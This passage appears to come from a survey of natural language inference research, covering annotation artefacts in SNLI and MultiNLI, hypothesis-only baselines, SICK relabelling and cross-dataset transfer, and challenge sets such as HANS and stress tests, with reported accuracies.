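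Their main rule was to assume that both sentences describe the same people and the same event wherever that is plausible. So "A woman is walking" contradicts "A man is walking". Sentences about different activities contradict each other only if one person could hardly do both at once, as with fasting and eating but not walking and dancing.

Each of the 3,138 pairs received a strictly logical label, a common-sense label or both, because many disagreements come from mixing the two. For example, the fact that a woman is cutting a tomato doesn't logically imply that she is slicing it, but most people would accept the inference. Only 307 pairs received different labels under the two readings.

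By the logical labels, 699 pairs changed from neutral to contradiction, about two-thirds of all changes among the three labels. In one of these pairs, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on a beach in the premise and sitting on it in the hypothesis. A model trained on SNLI could reasonably label that pair a contradiction.

But these corrections can explain less than half of the deficit on SICK. In the test set, the corrected label differs from the original in 575 of 4,927 pairs, or about 12%. Even if a model trained on SNLI gave the corrected label for all of those pairs, scoring it against the corrected labels would raise its accuracy by only about 12 points. BERT trained on SNLI scores about 28 points lower than BERT trained on SICK.

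Labelling conventions could still account for more than 12 points, because SNLI's definition of contradiction is broader than the one used in the corrected SICK labels. An SNLI writer who read that a woman was walking could write "A woman is dancing" as a false description of the photo. In the corrected SICK, that pair would be labelled neutral.

The relabelled data also let us change the labels while keeping the sentences the same, which we can't do when comparing SNLI with SICK. RoBERTa trained on the original labels scored 90.5% against the original test labels and 83.9% against the logical ones. RoBERTa trained on the logical labels scored 87.9% against the logical test labels. Changing the labels, with no unfamiliar text, therefore produced a source drop of 6.6 points (from 90.5%) and a target drop of 4.0 points (from 87.9%).

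BERT gained less from the corrections. Its accuracy against the logical labels was 80.6% after training on the original labels and 81.4% after training on the logical ones. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that the changed pairs were too small a minority for BERT to learn much from them.

### Transfer to and from SICK in 2025

Better pretrained models have barely improved transfer to SICK. In *MorphNLI*, Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested the large RoBERTa after training on MultiNLI. It scored 89.9% on MultiNLI, about six points more than the base-size BERT had in 2018, but only 56.6% on SICK, less than two points above BERT's 55.0%.

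RoBERTa trained on SICK did about as badly on MultiNLI, scoring 53.0%. This is less surprising, because SICK has a tiny training set and was designed to exclude names and modal verbs. RoBERTa scores almost the same on each dataset when trained on it, so the source and target drops are similar: 33.3 and 34.0 points from MultiNLI to SICK, and 37.6 and 36.9 points from SICK to MultiNLI.

Negru and colleagues tried to improve transfer by splitting each inference into small steps. A language model rewrites the premise into the hypothesis through a series of edits, first replacing phrases, then removing some, then inserting others. An ordinary NLI model judges whether each version follows from the one before. The whole pair is labelled an entailment if every step is one, and otherwise takes the label of the first step that isn't. They hoped that a model that has overfitted to one dataset's long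 and complicated pairs could still judge a single edit.

| RoBERTa trained on | Tested on | Whole pair at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | SICK | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.6% | 57.7% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| SICK | MultiNLI | 53.0% | 58.3% |

The steps added 5.3 points when RoBERTa moved from SICK to MultiNLI. They added only 1.1 points from MultiNLI to SICK, a gain that could be due to chance, and they lowered accuracy on the model's own dataset. The larger gain may not come entirely from the smaller steps, because the rewriting model learned from SNLI pairs and the researchers had filtered its training examples with a classifier partly trained on MultiNLI.

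A version of BART, another pretrained model, scored 59.3% on SICK after training on SNLI, MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. That is almost exactly what BERT had scored in 2018 after training on SNLI and MultiNLI.

The steps help little on SICK, perhaps because they mainly help with unfamiliar and complicated sentences, and SICK's sentences are already simple. Splitting up a pair also can't show whether the annotators thought both sentences described the same man.

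But neutral labels can't be the whole problem. In visual entailment, the premise is a picture instead of a sentence. *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) took models trained on a visual version of SNLI and tested them on a visual version of SICK. It found similar transfer problems, even though that test set has no neutral pairs.

Negru and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, without fine-tuning it on either dataset. It scored 83.6% on MultiNLI but only 60.4% on SICK. They read its explanations for 20 SICK pairs and found that in six it had wrongly treated both sentences as describing the same situation. In one pair, the premise is "A dog has its head inside a red and green gift bag", and the hypothesis is that a red and brown dog does not have its nose in a holiday gift bag. GPT-4o treated the two dogs as the same dog and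 labelled the pair a contradiction.

They suspect that GPT-4o picked up this assumption from SNLI, which has been online for years and was probably in its training data. However, people who read two similar sentences side by side may well make the same assumption, and Kalouli and colleagues adopted it as a rule when they corrected SICK. Some of GPT-4o's answers may therefore be wrong only by SICK's original labels. But even with the 575 corrected test labels, its score could be at most 72%, far below the 90.6% that RoBERTa reaches after training on SICK.

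## How much can a model score without reading the premise?

A simple classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labels about 67% of SNLI's test pairs and 54% of MultiNLI's, compared with about a third for random guessing. Researchers call such a classifier a hypothesis-only baseline. They train and test it like any other NLI model, but with every premise removed.

A model that doesn't read the premise should fail, because whether the hypothesis follows depends on the premise. If the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI had worded all three kinds alike, no classifier could score above one third without the premise. Any higher score therefore means that the wording helps to predict the label. In datasets where one label is more common than the others, the score to beat is that label's share of the examples.

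Three groups independently ran this test in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier whose only features are the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a BiLSTM on each of ten datasets. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) found the same flaw in SNLI with Naive Bayes, an even simpler method based on word counts.

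| Test data | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | BiLSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| SICK | 56.9% | Not tested | 56.9% |

A classifier would score 67% if it labeled half the pairs correctly and chose labels at random for the rest. It would score 54%, the figure for MultiNLI, if it labeled about three in ten correctly and chose at random for the rest. Pretrained models do somewhat better. The best one tested in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) scored 61.7% on MultiNLI's hypotheses alone.

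On SICK, the BiLSTM predicted "neutral" every time and gained nothing from the hypotheses. That makes sense, since nobody wrote SICK's sentences to fit a label. But SICK has few training pairs, and a stronger classifier might find useful cues. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple features, including negation, predicted SICK's labels well.

A high score can have causes other than writers' habits. In one of the ten datasets, the hypotheses are about whether something in the premise was sentient, aware or moving. The BiLSTM scored 86.6% on it, while always guessing the most common label would score 65.4%. This is partly because experts, for example, are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues regard this as background knowledge, which is a different problem from an annotation artefact.

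Researchers still run this check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of 21 to 29 without the premise, below the 33 expected from guessing. However, it apparently used prompted general-purpose models instead of a trained classifier. This is a weaker test, because a model that never trains on a dataset's hypotheses can't learn the habits of the people who wrote them.

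### What gives the label away

To find the tell-tale words, Poliak and colleagues divided the number of hypotheses that contain a word and have a given label by the number that contain the word at all:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

If a word is unrelated to the label, about one third of the hypotheses containing it should have each label. But 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were labeled contradiction, as were 100% of those containing "Nobody". Gururangan and colleagues found similar words using a related measure. The table shows the pattern for one SNLI premise, in which a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock.

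| Label | Tell-tale words in SNLI | Likely strategy | Hypothesis for the bamboo seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replace something specific with something general, or an exact number with a vague one | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, because | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
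| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

These word choices helped workers write the three sentences for each premise quickly. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and Flickr30k has many photos of dogs, so changing the dog to a cat is an easy way to write a contradiction. Sentence length also helps predict the label, because workers often wrote entailments by cutting words from the premise and neutral sentences by adding them. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer.

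The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example about two dogs already contains "animals outdoors", "to catch a stick" and a couch. In the third of SNLI's training data that Proebsting and Poliak (2025) examined in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" were contradictions. The paper also reports similar artefacts when language models followed SNLI's instructions.

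Removing a few words wouldn't fix the data, because each one is rare. Most hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions, but only about 3% of contradictions contain the word. The classifiers score well by combining many weak clues.

### The same habits in new genres

These clues mostly still work in genres with no training data, which make up MultiNLI's mismatched sets. The fastText classifier scores 1.6 points lower on the mismatched set than on the matched one, and the BiLSTM only 0.3 points lower. Both still score at least 17 points higher than always guessing the most common label.

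"Outdoors" is typical of photo captions, but a worker can use "never" or "nothing" to write a false sentence about a travel guide or a fundraising letter. This may partly explain why models that read both sentences lose so little accuracy on the mismatched sets.

The habits appeared even when doctors wrote the hypotheses. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018) introduced MedNLI, a dataset that doctors wrote by following the same procedure with sentences from the notes of intensive-care patients. The fastText classifier scored 61.9 on MedNLI's hypotheses, between its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI.

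Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that physicians used medical versions of the crowdworkers' strategies. They wrote entailments by replacing a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic". They wrote neutral hypotheses by suggesting a likely cause, such as a drug overdose behind a patient's confusion. For contradictions, they often wrote that the patient was fine, and 84% of the pairs that fit this pattern were contradictions.

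By contrast, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation doesn't go with contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions.

### How much do models that read both sentences rely on the clues?

Gururangan and colleagues ran their fastText classifier on each test set, then put the pairs it got right in an Easy set and the rest in a Hard set. SNLI-Hard is about a third of SNLI's test set. They then tested three models of the time, ESIM, DAM and DIIN, all trained on both the premise and the hypothesis.

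| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI-Hard | SNLI, Easy | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 77.0% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The models surely use artefacts to some extent, but the drop of about 14 points on SNLI-Hard is a poor measure of how much. SNLI-Hard contains only examples that the fastText classifier got wrong, so a model that made the same predictions as the classifier would score zero. ESIM scores 71.3%, which shows that it gets a lot from the premise.

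The Hard pairs are also difficult for other reasons. In about 7% of SNLI's checked pairs, the majority overruled the pair's author. The clues in these pairs tend to point to the author's label, so the classifier gets them wrong and they end up in the Hard set. Such pairs could make up as much as a fifth of SNLI-Hard. The remaining clues also often point to the wrong label. Once the Easy contradictions with "no" are removed, most hypotheses with "no" have some other label, so even a slight reliance on the word lowers the score.

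Later models do better on SNLI-Hard, but they also do better on the easy pairs. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023), DeBERTa scores 92.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 84.6% on SNLI-Hard. Its error rate roughly doubles, from 7.5% to 15.4%, as does ESIM's, from 14.2% to 28.7%. DeBERTa's accuracy drops by about eight points, less than ESIM's, but this may simply mean that DeBERTa makes fewer mistakes of every kind.

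Another way to look for shortcuts is to damage the sentences until they barely make sense. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) deleted whole word classes from MultiNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base, which scores 83.7% on the intact matched development set.

| Change to the sentences | Training data only | Test data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
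| Delete verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Delete nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| Keep only nouns and verbs | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

BERT loses only three points when the training sentences have no nouns, and it still gets about 70% right when the nouns are missing from the test sentences instead. Talman and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on other clues in the data. Adverbs matter a lot for such a small word class, probably because "not" and "never" count as adverbs.

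I don't think all of this accuracy comes from artefacts. One test pair without nouns has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a." BERT correctly predicts contradiction, and a person could guess that too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". The training-only results are even weaker evidence of artefacts, because BERT already learned about nouns in pretraining and the test sentences are intact.

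The damage lowers scores much more on Adversarial NLI, where hypothesis-only accuracy is also lower, at around 50%. Deleting the nouns from its first-round test set lowered the large RoBERTa's score by 30 points. But the premises in Adversarial NLI are longer and come from different sources, so the nouns may matter more there.

### Is every telling word a flaw?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine, so in a fair test of understanding no single word should help to predict the label. For SNLI, each label should then have a probability of one third given any word. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a particular label, the deviation from one third in standard errors is

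z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

Because they tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that goes with one label 40% of the time crosses it after about 1,200 occurrences. Even ordinary words cross it, including "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, perhaps because workers used them to add purposes.

Collecting more data the same way doesn't weaken the correlation between a word and a label. Suppose two labels are equally common, and writers discard a fraction r of the examples in which a certain word has the less expected label. The word then has the more expected label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain it. If r is one half, that share is two-thirds, regardless of the dataset's size.

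Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that nearly every word correlates with labels in any realistic data, so a correlation alone can't identify a harmful shortcut. For example, if reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The correlation with "pizza" is risky because other reviewers may hate pizza. Telling the two correlations apart requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts.

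In NLI, adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a model that ignored the word would do worse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues more generally that labels often depend on features that researchers call spurious. The mistake is to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction regardless of the premise.

### Do models ignore the premise?

A hypothesis-only score can't show whether a model given the premise ignores it, because the score comes from a different model that never saw a premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, a girl walks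 an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

The base-size RoBERTa, trained on both premise and hypothesis, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right. A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers, which were now wrong. So RoBERTa does use the premise, but 73% is well below its 91% on the ordinary test set. It did worst on pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment, getting 42% right. Perhaps it tends to label a hypothesis neutral when the hypothesis adds a detail or purpose, even if the premise supports the addition.

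Elazar and colleagues ran a larger test on MultiNLI and got a less reassuring result. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from another pair, which should make the answer neutral. They checked 50 of the new pairs by hand, and all were neutral. The 11 fine-tuned models with at least 83% accuracy on ordinary pairs changed 64% to 82% of their answers. The large RoBERTa model gave the same answer as before about 30% of the time.

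This test doesn't work on SNLI, because neutral was the correct label for only 70% of the swapped pairs. SNLI's labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene, so two random captions may contradict each other if both mention a man or a dog, as they often do.

A strong partial-input score didn't reliably predict that models trained on the full input would keep their answers after a swap. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, models did well with part of the input missing, but those trained on the full input changed their answers at least 97% of the time.

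Models trained on MultiNLI may fail partly because the dataset's neutral hypotheses were written about their premises, so a completely unrelated pair is a new kind of example. When Elazar and colleagues added unrelated pairs to the training data, labelled neutral, the share of answers that the large T5 changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%, so the standard test did not show the improvement.

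## What does HANS test, and why did models score below chance?

HANS tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails a hypothesis just because it contains all the hypothesis's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced this challenge set and used it to test four models trained on MultiNLI. The models labelled nearly every pair as an entailment, although only half are. On the other half they mostly scored under 10%, while guessing between the two labels would score 50%.

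HANS stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect the shortcuts that HANS targets, because a model has to compare the premise and the hypothesis to use them.

### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models learn three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

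| Heuristic | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

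The heuristics are nested. A clause is an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. So the subsequence heuristic covers every pair that the constituent heuristic covers, and lexical overlap covers them all. The reverse isn't true. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in the sentence about the senator, but it isn't a grammatical unit, because "the lawyer" is part of the phrase "near the lawyer".

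These rules usually give the right label in MultiNLI's training data, so learning them helps models fit it. In the table, the count for each heuristic includes the counts for any narrower heuristics.

| Heuristic | Training pairs that support it | Training pairs that contradict it | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
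| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions may not teach a model much about word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. In one of the other 128, the premise calls consistency a subcategory of accuracy and the hypothesis reverses the two. Without the negated exceptions, the overlap rule is right about 94% of the time.

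Pairs with full overlap are also rare. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted them and found 2,139 entailments, 69 neutral pairs and 172 contradictions among about 392,000 training pairs, or 0.6% of the total. A model has little to gain in training from learning the 241 neutral and contradiction pairs, since getting them all wrong would lower its training accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. McCoy and colleagues expected such exceptions to be rare in any dataset in which crowdworkers write the hypotheses, because they were rare even across MultiNLI's varied genres.

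### Thirty templates

To get enough exceptions, McCoy and colleagues generated them from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They also kept the three groups from overlapping, so in the lexical overlap group, for example, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

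HANS uses a vocabulary, mostly of people such as doctors, judges and actors, in which the nouns and verbs combine plausibly, so that models can't pass or fail for irrelevant reasons. If a premise about a student reading a book came with the hypothesis "The book read the student", for example, a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without using the premise.

HANS also uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each of the constructions that a template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if "believed" only ever took a noun as its object in the training data.

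HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But a reader would normally infer that the actor didn't, which suggests contradiction. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction after each model had picked a label, but adding the two labels' probabilities or merging the labels before training gave similar results.

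### How four models answered

McCoy and colleagues picked three of their four models to match the three heuristics. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order, so it seemed likely to rely on lexical overlap. ESIM reads words in sequence, which might favour the subsequence heuristic. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar, which might favour the constituent heuristic. The fourth was base-size BERT, which they included because it was among the best models on MultiNLI.

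| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

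The models' errors didn't match the heuristics each model was expected to adopt. ESIM can represent word order but did no better than Decomposable Attention, which can't. SPINN was the weakest of the four models on MultiNLI, yet it did better than both ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the non-entailed constituent pairs, where it was expected to fail. All three learned from the same data, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics that a model with the right structure can use.

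BERT did best on the non-entailed half, but its average there was still only 12%. It had learned some exceptions and not others.

| Non-entailed pair | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 39% |
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% |
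| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 50% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 0% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 22% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 8% |

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects is surprising because BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge, but that it hadn't learned from MultiNLI how to apply that knowledge to inference. All four models improved after training on additional pairs built like those in HANS, and BERT became nearly perfect, which supports this conclusion.

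BERT's individual scores are less reliable than they look, because copies of a model that differ only in their random seed can score very differently on HANS. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) trained another base-size BERT on MultiNLI, and it got 73% of the subject-object swaps right.

### How a score of 50% can hide a single answer

On HANS as a whole, none of the four models scored below chance. The average of its six groups is 55% for BERT and between 50% and 51% for the others, which makes them look as though they were guessing. They weren't. The two halves of HANS are the same size, so overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on the entailed half, a(E), and on the non-entailed half, a(N):

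overall accuracy = (a(E) + a(N)) / 2

Suppose a model answers "entailment" for a fraction q of the pairs, regardless of what they mean. It gets q of the entailed half right and 1 − q of the non-entailed half, so its overall accuracy is (q + 1 − q)/2, or 50%, for any q. A model that tosses a coin (q = 0.5) and one that always answers "entailment" (q = 1) therefore have the same overall accuracy, but on the non-entailed half the first scores 50% and the second scores 0%.

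A model that picked one of its three labels at random would get 67% of the non-entailed half right, because it would answer "entailment" only a third of the time. BERT's score of 12% therefore shows a consistent bias toward "entailment", not just confusion.

If a paper gives only the overall accuracy and the share of "entailment" answers, we can still work out the accuracy on each half of HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained ten copies of the base-size BERT on MultiNLI. On average, the models scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. If a(E) and a(N) are the accuracies on the entailed and non-entailed halves, the overall accuracy is (a(E) + a(N))/2 and the share of "entailment" answers is (a(E) + 1 − a(N))/2. Solving the two equations gives about 97% on the entailed half and 7% on the other.

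### Are the sentences just too hard?

Some HANS sentences are awkward, and people misread sentences like them. McCoy and colleagues mention an older experiment in which some participants, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", said that Jerry had played the violin. To find out how hard HANS is for people, McCoy and colleagues gave samples of it to crowdworkers and to three linguists who didn't know the dataset.

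The linguists got 97% right, so the labels are mostly correct and people can work out the answers. The crowdworkers got 76%, whereas workers from the same marketplace scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder than MultiNLI for ordinary readers. The 76% may overstate crowdworkers' accuracy, because it excludes the 105 of 200 participants who failed at least one of ten easy check questions.

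But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, getting 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the non-entailed ones. They should have done worse on the non-entailed half if it were harder, or if people also tended to accept any hypothesis built from the premise's words. So the difficulty of HANS can't explain why BERT scored 97% on the entailed half and 12% on the non-entailed half.

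### Full overlap in ordinary captions

HANS sentences are artificial, many of them about lawyers and senators, and MultiNLI contains little like them. But models make the same mistake on sentences that people wrote. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT-base on MultiNLI and sorted SNLI's pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. In one pair with full overlap, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, and a young man hugs him in the hypothesis.

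| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above zero but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

Mistaken labels may explain some of the failures at full overlap, since nobody checked most of SNLI's labels. Still, 13.3% is close to BERT's average on the non-entailed half of HANS, so the HANS templates are unlikely to be the main cause of BERT's low score there.

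The problem almost disappears when the hypothesis contains even one word that isn't in the premise. This is probably because a new word, such as "women" in place of "men", often reveals the contradiction, while at full overlap only the arrangement of the words can show that the meaning has changed. When few words overlap, BERT makes the opposite mistake and rejects many hypotheses that do follow from the premise. HANS can't detect this because all its pairs have full overlap.

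These results show that overlap and the answer "entailment" are correlated, but not that overlap causes the answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this by changing the sentences. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI without seeing the labels. Ten patterns passed their statistical checks, and three of these were forms of word overlap associated with entailment. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a different model checked the result. In a manual check, 94 of 100 rewritten pairs had kept their label. Removing overlap made both BERT and RoBERTa less confident in "entailment". Rewriting a pair also changes other things about it, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but this is good evidence that the models use overlap itself as a cue.

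### Stress tests

HANS is based on a guess about what models might learn. A year earlier, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had started from the mistakes of an actual model, Nie and Bansal's entry to the RepEval competition. In a sample of 100 matched pairs that the model got wrong, they blamed word overlap for 29% of the errors, negation for 13% and missing background knowledge for 12%, and could find no cause for 26%. They then built six automatic tests around the common causes and tried them on that model and five others.

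| Stress test | Change | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary matched pairs | 63.5% to 74.2% |
| Antonyms | Replace a word with its opposite | 6.3% to 36.4% |
| Numbers | Change a quantity, or add "more than" or "less than" | 21.2% to 31.3% |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% to 58.3% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% to 52.4% |
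| Length | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.0% to 63.7% |
| Spelling | Misspell a word in the hypothesis | 51.1% to 68.3% |

The additions can't change the correct label, because joining a statement to something that is always true doesn't change its meaning. Yet "and false is not true" cut Nie and Bansal's score from 74.2% to 39.5%. The researchers had expected the word "not" to make the models wrongly answer "contradiction", but they mostly answered "neutral". The added words lower the share of the hypothesis that appears in the premise, which seems to have led the models to treat the hypothesis as containing new information.

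In the antonym test, the two sentences share all but one word, and about 86% of the models' errors were predictions of "entailment". The "word overlap" test, despite its name, reduces overlap, which makes it nearly the reverse of HANS. Together, the stress tests showed that models treated high overlap as a sign of entailment and low overlap as a sign against it.

Training on these additions didn't help much. A BiLSTM trained on pairs that ended in "and false is not true" scored 68.9% on the test with that ending, but 49.0% when the ending changed to "and green is not red".

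### Changing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested knowledge of word meanings. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. For example, a man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar. Every replacement appeared in SNLI's training data. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. The researchers estimated that people would get 94.1% of these right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set.

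The models scored lower on these pairs than on the ordinary test set, even though the pairs are easier. ESIM trained on SNLI fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. KIM, the version of ESIM with facts from WordNet, lost only about five points, so ESIM's main problem was missing word knowledge.

ESIM had learned the word pairs that its training data covered well. It got 96% of the colour changes right but only 3% of the planet changes, and captions rarely mention planets. Its accuracy was 40% when no contradiction in the training data had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis, and 91% when five to nine did. It also got 99.7% of the synonyms right, but Glockner and colleagues suspected that this was due to word overlap, since the rest of the sentence is identical and the correct answer is "entailment".

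A high score on this test is hard to interpret because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A model that always answered "contradiction" would get 87%, more than KIM's 83.5%. Glockner and colleagues recommended using the set only alongside SNLI's ordinary test. HANS has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments for each heuristic, which avoids this problem as long as researchers report the scores for each separately.

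### Which failures did pretraining repair first?

Chien and Kalita compared ESIM and BERT on all three challenge sets. By 2019, BERT had largely solved the one-word substitutions but still got most of the non-entailed half of HANS wrong.

| Test | ESIM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 76.8% | 84.2% |
| One-word substitutions | 65.6% | 92.2% |
| Stress tests, average | 68.4% | 74.3% |
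| HANS, non-entailed: overlap | 1.6% | 54.7% |
| HANS, non-entailed: subsequence | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| HANS, non-entailed: constituent | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The comparison on one-word substitutions isn't quite fair, because ESIM's 65.6% comes from Glockner and colleagues, who trained it on SNLI alone. When they added MultiNLI, its accuracy rose to 74.9%, which still leaves BERT about 17 points ahead. BERT probably learned that Mars and Venus are different planets from pretraining on billions of words, while ESIM couldn't learn this from a few hundred thousand captions. The pretraining text must also have included many sentences with "unless", "or" and "said that", but BERT rarely used what it had learned about them when judging entailment.

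Later models did better on these sentences. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on samples of HANS without any training examples. GPT-4 got 100% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80% of the constituent pairs.

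## Why do identically trained models differ so much on HANS?

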